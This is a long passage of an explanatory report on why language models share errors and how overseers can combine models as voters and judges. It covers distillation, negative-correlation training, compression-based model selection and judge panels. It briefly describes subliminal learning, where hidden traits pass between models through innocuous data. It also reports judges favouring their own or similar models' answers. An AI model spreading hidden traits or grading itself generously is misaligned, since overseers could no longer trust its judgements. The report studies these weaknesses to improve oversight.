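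Developers sometimes train a model on text or judgements from another model, which is called distillation. This could spread errors directly between companies, because the new model learns to imitate the other model's mistakes along with its correct answers.

An experiment by Goel and colleagues lets us estimate how often this happens. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a larger model learns from a smaller model's answers. They used four small teachers, from Google, Alibaba, Meta and Microsoft, and three larger students, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, on 15 tasks with two possible answers each. As a comparison, they also trained a copy of each student on correct answers. Looking only at new questions that this copy got right, we can see how the student did depending on its teacher:

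| The teacher's answer | Share of questions the student gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Right | 3% |
| Wrong | 28% |

The tasks have only two answers, so a student that gets the same question wrong as its teacher gives the same wrong answer. The students repeated about 44% of the teacher's errors on the questions they had trained on.

Some of the 28% has causes other than imitation. Questions that fool the teacher are probably harder, and retraining a model on a different random part of the correct answers changes about 11% of its answers. But the gap between 3% and 28% is large enough to suggest that imitation accounts for much of the 28%. Students repeated about 27% of the errors of teachers from their own company and 28% of the errors of teachers from other companies, so company made little difference. Students also learned correct answers from their teachers. When the teacher was right and the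 copy trained on correct answers was wrong, the student was right 42% of the time.

This shows that errors can pass from one company's model to another's, at least in small models. How much this happens between leading developers is unknown, because they rarely say which models' outputs they train on. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation out of their results, but one developer's model can still be distilled from another's. Some developers of open models do disclose whose outputs they used. For example, some of the Llama 2 and Mistral models that Itzhak and colleagues tested were tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. These models still resembled other models with the same base more than they resembled models tuned on the same conversations.

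Traits can also pass between models in ways that a developer could not see by reading the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning. In one of their experiments, a model with an induced liking for owls wrote lists of numbers that did not mention owls, and another copy of the same base model came to prefer owls after training on those lists. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different bases, so subliminal learning is a likely route for hidden traits to spread within a model family, but probably not a major reason why separately pretrained models make the same mistakes.

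### Which causes are established

| Suspected cause | Best evidence | How strong is the case? |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model or shared early training | Controlled, on small models | Established for related models |
| Training on another model's answers | Controlled, on small models | Established that errors can pass; how common it is among leading developers is unknown |
| Similar web text | Correlational | Plausible, and probably important |
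| Test questions seen in training | Correlational | Plausible; affects which questions models miss more than which wrong answers they give |
| Same architecture | One natural experiment | Plausible as a partial cause |
| Greater size alone | Controlled, on next-token predictions | Evidence points slightly the other way |
| Similar instruction and preference training | Correlational, with some confounding | Plausible |

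The established causes best explain why related models share errors. The engineer hopes that models different companies pretrained separately will differ, but similar web text seems the most likely cause of the errors they share. It would explain why Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B could answer invented questions even before instruction training, though nobody has shown directly that it is the cause.

Researchers can rarely tell from public data whether shared errors come from training data, architecture or post-training, because a developer usually changes several of these at once. If two models from the same company share more errors than models from different companies, the cause could be any of the three or a combination. Similarly, a model from 2024 has typically learned from newer text, had more post-training and become more capable than a model from 2021, so any of these could explain a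 difference between them.

Researchers usually can't separate the causes of shared errors statistically because they don't know what each model was trained on. Kim and colleagues used the features they could observe, such as company and accuracy, and on some data also size and architecture. Those features explained 34% of the variation in how often models gave the same wrong answer on the Hugging Face questions and 61% on HELM. Overlap in training data might explain much of the rest, but most of the companies on HELM have not published the information needed to calculate it. Many developers that release their models' weights also keep their training text private.

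The cleanest experiment would be to pretrain the same network on different corpora, apply identical post-training, and compare the errors. Itzhak and colleagues considered a version of this for their study of biases but rejected it as "costly and unrealistic".

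## Making or choosing models that err differently

A developer could try to train models to make different mistakes. An overseer who can't train models can look for existing ones that fail on different questions. Researchers have tried to train neural networks to differ since the 1990s, but the few attempts with language models have been small and mostly disappointing. Choosing existing models takes fewer resources, and Tieman and Markou have found a measure that weakly predicts which pairs fail together.

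### Penalising models for erring together

Researchers call a group of models whose outputs they combine an ensemble. In negative correlation learning, they train all the members at once and penalise each one for erring in the same way as the rest. *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) credits the method to Liu and Yao, who proposed it in 1999. *Stochastic Configuration Networks Ensemble for Large-Scale Data Analytics* (2017) gives the usual formula for models that predict a number. Each member m has a loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

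loss = ½ × [(f_m − y)² − λ × (f_m − f̄)²]

Here f_m is the member's prediction, y is the right answer, and f̄ is the ensemble's average prediction. The loss falls as the member's prediction gets closer to the right answer or farther from the average. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the distance from the average counts.

Suppose the right answer is 10, λ is 0.5 and two members both predict 12. Each has a squared error of 4 and matches their average, so its loss is 2. If one predicts 12 and the other 8, each still has a squared error of 4, but their average is now exactly right. Each is 2 away from that average, so its loss falls to 1.

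If λ is 1, the members' losses add up to a multiple of the squared error of their average, so training optimizes only the group's answer. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) found that deep networks trained this way generally do worse than networks trained separately. The members can appear diverse without learning anything different. In the example, one could predict 110 and the other −90. Their average would still be 10, but neither prediction would be useful alone. This would be especially bad for an overseer who reads each adviser's answer separately.

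In *Deep Negative Correlation Classification*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2022) adapted negative correlation learning to deep classifiers. Their version lets the developer control the trade-off between accuracy and diversity, and they report good results even when the ensemble members share much of their network.

### More different training, less similar errors

Penalties are not the only way to get different errors. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image-recognition models that their developers had trained in ordinary ways. They took one common model, ResNet-50, as a base and grouped the others by how far their training departed from it. The groups, from nearest to furthest, differed in:

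- only the random starting point
- training settings
- architecture
- training objective
- training data

For each pair, they counted the images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly. This share rose along the list. They mostly compared models with 74% to 78% accuracy, so large differences in accuracy do not explain the rise.

Combining models also helped more when their training differed more. ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of images, and ALIGN, which had a different objective and training data, was right on 75.5%. Together they were right on 83.4%. The combination followed whichever model was more confident, and the models tended to be confident about different things. For example, the CLIP model did better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. Adding the weaker ALIGN to a model with 80.9% accuracy raised the result to 84.9%.

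This illustrates Littlewood and Miller's argument, since different images were hard for the two methods. However, the models with the least similar errors usually differed in both objective and data, so the study can't show how much each contributed. The group in which only the objective changed had just two models.

The result may also not apply well to language models from different companies. Those companies collect much the same web text, so their models may be more like image models with different architectures than image models trained on different data. Training each model on a different part of the web might not help either. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite earlier work in which an ensemble of models each trained on part of a dataset was no more accurate than one model trained on all of it.

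### Attempts with language models

No one seems to have published an experiment that trained several full-size language models to err differently, then reported both how much their error correlation fell and how much accuracy they lost. The closest experiments are small or measure something else.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained ensembles of six small language models on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. An ensemble whose members differed only in their random starting points had a loss of 7.68, better than a single larger model trained with similar computing power. Three versions of negative correlation learning gave no significant improvement over that ensemble, and neither did putting extra weight on wrongly predicted tokens during training.

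Yunis also tried penalising each new model for representing text the same way as an earlier one. The same penalty had worked on images, where it raised accuracy on a new task from 29.8% to 35.7%. On language, the loss was 7.69, and four variations gave 7.69 to 7.72. The models' internal representations became less alike, but the training signals from their prediction errors stayed similar. Yunis concludes that the models satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions much.

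These results are weak evidence about larger models. Assuming the loss of 7.68 is in nats, the usual unit, it is as bad as guessing among about 2,000 equally likely tokens, so the models could barely predict the test text. Yunis also measured the ensemble's combined loss, which might not improve even if a penalty changed which errors the members share.

Chakrabarti and Balachundhar had more success, but within a single model. In *Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (2025), they froze the weights of a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and sent each input through it in several parallel streams. Each stream had its own small set of trainable weights, and a penalty discouraged the streams from having correlated internal features. The model then merged the streams into one answer.

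With the best number of streams for each test, scores on six hallucination tests rose by 14.6% on average. Scores on five tests of knowledge and general ability rose by 0.2%. The method added 0.008% to the cost of pretraining and made answers about 10% slower. The paper describes the gains as reductions in hallucination, which slightly overstates them. On the test with the largest gain, the score rose from 0.400 to 0.502, about a quarter. If the score is the share of right answers, errors fell from 60% to 50%, about a sixth.

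Making the streams more different was not always better. The table compares versions with four streams, using a similarity index that is 0 when the streams are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

| Version | Similarity of streams | Gain on hallucination tests |
|---|---|---|
| Streams share their trainable weights | 0.999 | 0.5% |
| Each stream has its own weights | 0.35 | 2.9% |
| Own weights and a penalty | 0.15 | 4.9% |
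| Own weights and a penalty, in the attention layers only | 0.41 | 12.8% |

The experiment shows that a penalty can make parts of a language model differ with almost no loss of general ability. It doesn't show that two separate models trained this way would catch each other's errors, and the engineer would still be consulting only one model.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for its answers, to train two judges from the same Qwen model. The training runs differed only in their random seed. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same collection. The second judge added only 0.11 effective votes. Changing the seed is the simplest way to get a second model, but it seems to do little to make the errors independent.

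A more direct approach is to reward models for differing. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) trains a model to reason from several people's points of view, with one reward for accuracy and another for diversity, and reports that the two goals helped each other. But its aim was to vary one model's reasoning, not to make two models fail on different questions. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) proposes rewarding copies of a small model for their collective result, and leaves open whether that would lower the correlation between the copies' errors.

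An overseer may not need new training. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), a single model wrote several interpretations of a yes-or-no question, answered each, and took a majority vote. This often did better than a vote among different models. The result is about accuracy, so it doesn't show that the errors became independent. Nogueira and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the prompt hardly helped when models wrote code. Reinterpreting a question probably helps most when the errors come from ambiguity, which may not be why the engineer's advisers miss a bug.

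### Changing a model's errors without making it worse

Goel and colleagues explain why controlled evidence is scarce. In their weak-to-strong experiments, the student gained more from a teacher's answers on tasks where the two models were less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after they controlled for the accuracy gap. To show that lower similarity caused the larger gains, they would need a way to make a model less similar without harming its capabilities, which they call "a challenging open problem".

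In the earlier example, models A and B each get 20 of 100 questions wrong and share 12 of those errors. If their errors were independent, they would share only 4. To reduce the overlap to 4 while keeping B's accuracy at 80%, training would have to correct 8 of the shared errors in B and make B wrong on 8 questions that both models now get right. A developer who knew how to correct the 8 errors would have no reason to add new ones, and B would then be right on 88 questions.

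A training penalty could also lower the measured correlation without reducing the number of errors the models share. If B became wrong on 20 more questions that A gets right, phi would fall from 0.50 to 0.20, but B would still miss the same 12 of the questions A misses and would be a much worse model. Researchers who claim to have decorrelated two models therefore need to report the models' accuracy and the number of questions both miss, as well as the correlation.

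Training could instead leave B wrong on the same 12 questions but make its wrong answers differ from A's. That would help an overseer who compares answers, but not the engineer, whose safe-or-unsafe question has only one wrong answer.

In a small example, Yunis trained a series of networks to differ by blocking each from using the features that earlier ones relied on most. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photo of a car or truck, and a normally trained network relied entirely on the digit. The later networks learned to use the photo, but they made more errors on new images because the photos were harder to classify. On a larger image task, the method did no better than random restarts.

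### Choosing models by how they write

Tieman and Markou's method compares models without training or an answer key. They collected the 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and used an ordinary file compressor to measure how different each pair of models' answers were.

**Compress the answers.** A compressor shortens a text by using patterns in it. If two answers use similar patterns, the compressor can shorten the second more once it has processed the first. Let C(x) be the compressed length of answer x, C(y) that of answer y, and C(xy) that of the two joined together. The distance between them is:

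distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose answer x compresses to 600 bytes and answer y to 500. If the joined text compresses to 900 bytes, the distance is (900 − 500) / 600 = 0.67. If the answers shared no patterns, the joined text would take 1,100 bytes and the distance would be 1.

Two answers can have a large distance just because they differ in length or in which characters they use. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times, which keeps the length and the characters but destroys the order, and measured the distances again. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line across all 703 pairs of models to predict the real distance from the shuffled one. Their measure of how differently two models write is the difference between the real distance and the prediction, averaged over the prompts.

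For example, the distance was 0.675 between a Granite model and a Hermes model, and 0.678 between GPT-5.6 and Grok. After the correction, Granite and Hermes scored −0.047, meaning they were closer than the characters and length of their answers would predict. GPT-5.6 and Grok scored +0.013, meaning they were slightly further apart than predicted.

Tieman and Markou measured shared failures separately, using questions from ten benchmarks that did not overlap with the open-ended prompts. They scored each pair of models by the rate at which both gave the same wrong answer, corrected for chance.

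The study ranked the pairs of models by writing distance and by shared failure. It then calculated the partial rank correlation between the two rankings, which removes the effects of each pair's average accuracy, the gap in accuracy between the two models, and how similar their answers were in meaning.

Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer failures, with a partial rank correlation that averaged −0.216 over the ten benchmarks (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The estimate was negative on all ten, though the intervals for six of them included zero. The effect was strongest on the hardest material, at −0.45 for Humanity's Last Exam and −0.34 for GPQA. The average corrected agreement was 0.167 in the band of pairs that wrote most similarly and 0.086 in the band that wrote most differently. Differences in meaning had no such effect, as the earlier comparison of open-ended answers found.

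In the earlier example, two models with independent errors would give the same wrong answer on about 7% of the questions that at least one of them misses. Given the figures above, the pairs of models that write most alike would do so on about 22%, and the pairs that write least alike on about 15%. Choosing models that write differently would therefore remove about half of the excess over 7%.

Choosing between particular pairs of models is much less reliable than comparing the averages of large groups. With a rank correlation of −0.216, if two pairs were alike in accuracy and meaning, the pair that wrote more differently would share fewer failures only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

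The result also depends on the corrections. The table shows the average correlation with shared failure for several measures, with accuracy held constant in every row.

| Measure of difference between two models | Correlation with shared failure |
|---|---|
| Raw compression distance | +0.10 |
| Compression distance between shuffled answers | +0.15 |
| Corrected compression distance | −0.15 |
| Difference in meaning | −0.02 |
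| Corrected compression distance, with meaning also held constant | −0.22 |
| Difference in meaning, with corrected compression distance also held constant | +0.16 |

Without the shuffling step, pairs that were further apart shared slightly more failures. The step is justified because answer length and character mix are poor evidence about what a model knows. But an overseer who skipped it and chose the pair whose compressed answers were furthest apart could do worse than chance. The estimate also depends on how one adjusts for accuracy. Tieman and Markou report −0.143 with a rank adjustment, −0.110 with a quadratic one and only −0.026 with a linear one. They argue, plausibly, that the rank adjustment suits the data better, but a result that can nearly vanish under another common adjustment needs replication.

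The method has other limits, several of which the paper states. It is observational, so it doesn't show that making two models write differently would make them fail differently. It compares pairs of models, and nobody has used it to build a panel and test whether the panel catches more errors. Another research group could also check the method with other compressors. Tieman and Markou found that three others ranked a small sample of pairs in much the same order, but they tested only one against shared failures.

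The engineer would find the method awkward to use because the correction compares each pair with all the others, and three advisers make only three pairs, too few to fit a useful line. She would need answers from dozens of models, or published scores that include hers. Tieman and Markou's scores are also for models as their providers served them, so a new version or different settings could change the scores.

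### Is a different developer enough?

Choosing models by developer requires no testing, and most people who mix models already do it. *Co-RL* (2026), a paper on training different models together, measured how much the models' errors overlapped before that training began. It held one model fixed, changed its partner and calculated error consistency. Compared with pairing the model with itself, a partner from the same family lowered error consistency by 0.04 for one fixed model and 0.07 for another, while a partner from a different family lowered it by 0.18 and 0.16. Family was a less reliable guide to how often the two models gave the same wrong answer. By that measure, a Llama model was the best partner for both fixed models, but the other partners did not rank by family.

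The evidence from judges is less encouraging. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that the advantage of mixing model families differed between its two datasets, and concludes that a difference in family alone does not consistently produce different errors. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differ.

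The correlation between models from the same three developers may also vary by task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared Claude, GPT and Gemini models on several optimisation problems. Their scores had correlations of 0.38 to 0.50 on a route-planning problem and −0.20 to −0.45 on a molecule-design problem. These differences could be noise. Other experiments in the paper used 15 runs each, and with that few runs a rank correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 is not statistically significant.

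Tieman and Markou call company and architecture labels "weak proxies" for independence. Their analysis doesn't show how weak, because they held accuracy and meaning constant but not the developer. Some of the model pairs that wrote most alike may have come from the same company, in which case the company's name alone would have identified them.

A shared developer or base model is a good reason to expect shared errors, but different developers are only a weak reason to expect independent ones. The engineer could use names to rule out near-copies, then test the remaining models on old payment code with known flaws and count the flaws that both models in each pair miss. This directly measures what she cares about, but 100 known flaws would be too few. With that many, a pair whose true rate of shared misses is 12% would usually miss between 6 and 18 flaws together, and a pair whose true rate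 is 8% would usually miss between 3 and 13. She would need several hundred flaws to tell the two pairs apart.

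## Panels of mixed families as voters and judges

The simplest way for an overseer to use several models is to have them vote. Researchers have tried this with models that grade text, label data, answer exam questions and write code. A mixed panel usually does better than its average member, but in most recent studies it did not do better than its best member.

### The case for a panel

In 2024, researchers typically used one large model, GPT-4, to grade other models' answers. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, instead proposed a panel of three smaller models from three companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each judge compared a model's answer to a question with a reference answer and decided whether it was correct, and the majority vote became the panel's verdict. The researchers measured each judge's agreement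 with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets of questions and cost a seventh to an eighth as much. However, each small judge also beat GPT-4 on the first two sets, so combining them added little to the panel's lead there. The panel scored 0.014 and 0.004 higher than its best member on those sets and 0.006 lower on the third. GPT-4's weakness was partly due to prompting, since telling it not to "overthink" raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

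The panel had a clearer lead in a second test, in which the judges scored chatbots' responses to difficult prompts. The researchers ranked the chatbots by these scores and compared the ranking with one based on users' votes. The correlation was 0.917 for the panel and 0.883 for its best members.

In the question-answering tests, the judges had a reference answer, so they mostly had to decide whether two texts meant the same thing. An overseer who needs a judge usually has no reference answer, so the judges have to rely on what they know.

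### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama 4 models. The judges worked without reference answers on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. On MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. Each item in these three datasets came with labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. On RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses to a prompt.

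| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

This is the panel of nine from the earlier example of effective votes, and its average phi of 0.39 comes from MNLI.

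For the three datasets with human labels, Kohli based the predictions in the last column on how often each judge gives each label when a particular label is correct. Kohli estimated these rates separately for items with strong, moderate and weak human agreement, then simulated each item 10,000 times, drawing each judge's vote independently and taking the majority. The real panel fell short of the prediction by 22 points on MNLI, 14 on SNLI and 7.6 on AlphaNLI.

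The panel did not meaningfully beat its best member anywhere. Its 0.2-point lead on MNLI is two items out of 1,000, and the panel had to break 11 ties. Removing any one of six judges made the panel more accurate on MNLI, though most gains were small. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, by 1.3 points.

Unanimous labels were also less reliable than an overseer might expect. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. When the judges disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. The judges had disagreed on about 250 of the roughly 280 items the majority got wrong. An overseer who rechecked every split vote would catch most of the panel's mistakes, but she would have to recheck two thirds of the items.

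Pairs of judges from the same company had an average phi of about 0.44 on MNLI, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. This difference is uncertain because only two of the 36 pairs were from the same company. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. The least correlated pair was Gemini and Llama 4 Scout at 0.16. Kohli also tried a panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families. It had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average panel of seven, and Kohli suggests that the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

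Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the output more random did not help either. Each change left the panel with about 2.2 effective votes. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, phi rose to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

Kohli tried to combine the votes better by weighting each judge by its accuracy and, separately, by using Dawid-Skene, which estimates each judge's error patterns from the votes alone. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction. Kohli concludes that the problem is the correlation between votes and that no better formula for combining them can fix it.

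This is too strong, because relying on the best judge alone is also a way of weighting votes, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Weighting votes in proportion to accuracy can't do this, because it gives a judge who is right 84% of the time only slightly more weight than one who is right 75% of the time. But Kohli identified the best judge from the same items used to score it, and an overseer would have to identify it in advance.

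### How much of the shortfall comes from the test?

Kohli counts the most common human label as correct, but people often disagreed. At least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer, so some of these shared errors are interpretations that many people also chose.

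Kohli simulated human panels by drawing ten labels per item at random, in proportion to the labels people had given. Each simulated vote depends only on the item, so the votes are conditionally independent. The ten votes were still worth only 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI because, as Eckhardt and Lee explained for software, voters err together if some items are harder than others. Nine such voters would be worth about 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 votes, compared with 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 for the nine models. So ambiguity accounts for a good part of the models' shortfall from nine votes, and their similarity to one another for much of the rest.

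Kohli's prediction for independent judges adjusts for difficulty only roughly, by sorting items into three bands according to how much people disagreed. This adjustment accounts for 6.8% of the gap on MNLI, and using ten bands accounts for 13.5%. But an item that people find clear may still be hard for models, and items within a band differ in difficulty. The 22-point gap is therefore an upper estimate of how much similar training hurts a panel. Ambiguity can't explain the whole gap, though, because the judges had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 items where people mostly agreed.

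Several of the judges were also old by the time of the study. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and stronger models than any of the nine were available by mid-2026. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear, because newer judges would make fewer mistakes, but Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In Kohli's study, the panel was much more accurate on RewardBench than on MNLI but had slightly fewer effective votes there.

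Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 models on the same three human-labelled datasets. They found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli found with nine judges. They also compared the spread of the models' labels on each item with the spread of 100 people's labels, a measure that does not need a single correct answer. The 32 models matched the human spread about as closely as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. On a separate set of online comments rated by people for toxicity, a different panel of 32 models matched the human spread about as closely as 1.5 people would. Adding more models of the same sort would have raised the first three figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

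### A panel that beat every member

The best evidence for voting comes from online shopping. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether product descriptions in four languages supported, contradicted or left open claims such as "colour: silver". They used seven models from seven companies, each with three different prompts, which made 21 judges. The judges checked 12,726 products.

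| Panel | Judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt (average) | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, one prompt (best) | 1 | 92.1% |
| One model, three prompts (average) | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt (average) | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% |

The 21 judges had an average phi of 0.36 and provided about 2.6 effective votes. Yet the panel was about three points more accurate than the best single judge. Three models with one prompt each also did better than one model with three prompts, for the same number of judgements.

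Scarinci and colleagues report an average phi of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Each family in their study had only one model, so 0.53 is the correlation between a model and itself with a different prompt. Kohli found a much smaller family effect, but the same-family pairs in that study were two different models from the same company. Together, the results suggest that consulting a second model helps noticeably more than rewording the question for the first, and that it matters less whether the second model comes from another company.

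The panel's lead over its best member is less certain than it appears in the table, because the panel helped determine the correct labels. The researchers generated each product description with an intended label. They accepted that label without a human check if the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of products. An expert decided the label for the remaining 11.1%. On the accepted items, the panel is therefore right by definition and any judge that disagrees with it is wrong.

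The researchers also had an expert recheck 400 of the accepted labels. The results imply that about 2.4% of the accepted labels are wrong, which is 2.1% of all labels. A rough correction for these errors lowers the panel's accuracy from 95.2% to about 93.1%. The best judge's accuracy could rise or fall, depending on how many of the mislabelled items it got right. If it got half of them right and repeated the panel's mistake on the rest, it would stay at 92.1%, and the panel's lead would shrink to one point. If it got three quarters right, the lead would disappear.

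Unanimous votes were much more reliable here than in Kohli's study. All 21 judges agreed on 36% of the products, and the expert found no mistakes in a sample of 100 of those labels. That result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, still well below Kohli's 9.1%. The difference is probably because a product description usually makes the correct label clear, whereas people disagreed about most of Kohli's items.

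### When a vote beats the best member

Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question and one of them is better than the other two. The majority differs from the best judge's answer only when the other two both disagree with it. Sometimes they correct it and sometimes they wrongly overrule it, so:

panel's accuracy − best judge's accuracy = (share of questions where the best judge is wrong and the other two are right) − (share where the best judge is right and the other two are wrong)

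The table applies this to a best judge that is right 90% of the time.

| The other two judges | They correct the best judge | They wrongly overrule it | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 80%, independent errors | 6.4% | 3.6% | 92.8% |
| Each right 70%, independent errors | 4.9% | 8.1% | 86.8% |
| Each right 80%, phi about 0.34 for every pair | 2.0% | 5.4% | 86.6% |

If errors are independent, the vote helps only when the other two judges are each right at least 75% of the time. Correlated errors raise that threshold. In the last row, the questions the best judge misses tend to be hard for the other two as well, so both are right on only a fifth of them. Both are wrong on 6% of the questions the best judge gets right. Other patterns of errors with the same phi would give the panel an accuracy between about 83% and 91%, so at best it would barely beat the best judge.

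Voting is more likely to help when the judges are similarly accurate, since it dilutes the judgments of one that is clearly better than the rest. For example, three judges that are each right 80% of the time, with a phi of 0.34, would reach about 83% by voting under the beta-binomial, a common statistical model of varying difficulty.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, with four options each. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Cohere's Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, about 10 points above the average model and higher than 11 of the 15, but 6 points below Gemini. Weak and strong models had equal votes, and when models were wrong they usually chose the same wrong option.

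At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers and voting can't recover them. If 15 models had guessed at random among four options, at least one would have been right on 98.7% of the questions. Some of the models that were right when most others were wrong may have been lucky. A better measure of what a group knows would count only answers that a model gives consistently when the options change order.

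On coding tasks, Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among different models' solutions achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among one model's solutions achieved even less. Each of the twelve models gained more from adding other models' solutions than from adding more of its own. The researchers counted a group as mixed if it included at least two models, and some of the twelve came from the same company, so this is evidence for mixing models more than for mixing families.

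The gains also depended heavily on the pair of models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, and voting among five of their solutions achieved 69% of the possible improvement. One pair of weak models did worse with voting than without. Even the strongest pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, solved fewer problems than GPT-OSS alone (97% versus 98%).

Li and colleagues tested every possible panel of five or seven judges from their 32. The most accurate judges never formed the best panel. Replacing at most two of them with judges that ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, but made different errors, raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The replaced judges were among the six most accurate and largely duplicated one another.

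This supports choosing members that differ, but the gains are small, between one and eleven more right answers on 1,000 items. Li and colleagues picked each panel from thousands of candidates and compared accuracy on the same items they used to pick it, so luck probably contributed to the gains. A fair test would choose the panel on one set of items and score it on another.

The engineer's choice depends on whether she knows which adviser is best. If she has no evidence, a vote protects her from picking a poor one. On Kohli's MNLI items, a judge picked at random was right 67.5% of the time and the panel 72.0%. If she has tested her advisers on a few hundred old changes with known flaws and one is clearly better, she should follow that one. She can still recheck the changes where the others disagree with it, which takes some time but doesn't let them overrule it.

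The best judge was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on RewardBench. Because a judge that does best on one kind of question may not do best on another, anyone choosing a judge should test the candidates on questions like those the judge will grade.

### Models that grade other models

Many people use a model to score other models, for instance to decide which one to buy or which answers to train on. Researchers have long known that a judge tends to favour its own output. On one set of questions tested by Verga and colleagues, each graded model got its most generous score, relative to human graders, when it judged itself. GPT-4 also ranked another version of GPT-4 second among the chatbots, while users had ranked it fourth.

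The usual remedy is a judge from another family. Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough. They asked 39 models 8,707 hard questions in free text, and nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Some judges, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 70B, were also among the graded models. The researchers also gave the models the same questions as a multiple-choice test to measure each model's accuracy and, using CAPA, how similar its answers were to the judge's.

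Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, which Goel and colleagues call affinity bias. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of answers from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B). The pattern held both within and across model families.

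Some of the correlation between similarity and score is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Similarity therefore accounted for 12% to 42% of the variance in scores that accuracy did not explain. The correlation was weakest for the largest judges, at 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.42 for Qwen2.5-72B. The control is imperfect because a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions may differ from its accuracy in free text, so part of the remaining correlation could reflect real quality.

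A judge can have an affinity bias without any liking for a familiar style. Suppose a judge marks an answer as right whenever it matches the answer it would have given itself. Its score for another model is then the share of questions on which the two agree, and:

judge's score − true accuracy = (share with the same wrong answer) − (share only the graded model gets right)

The table shows how a judge that is right on 80 of 100 questions would score four models. The judge is model B from the earlier example, and the equally good model with similar errors is model A.

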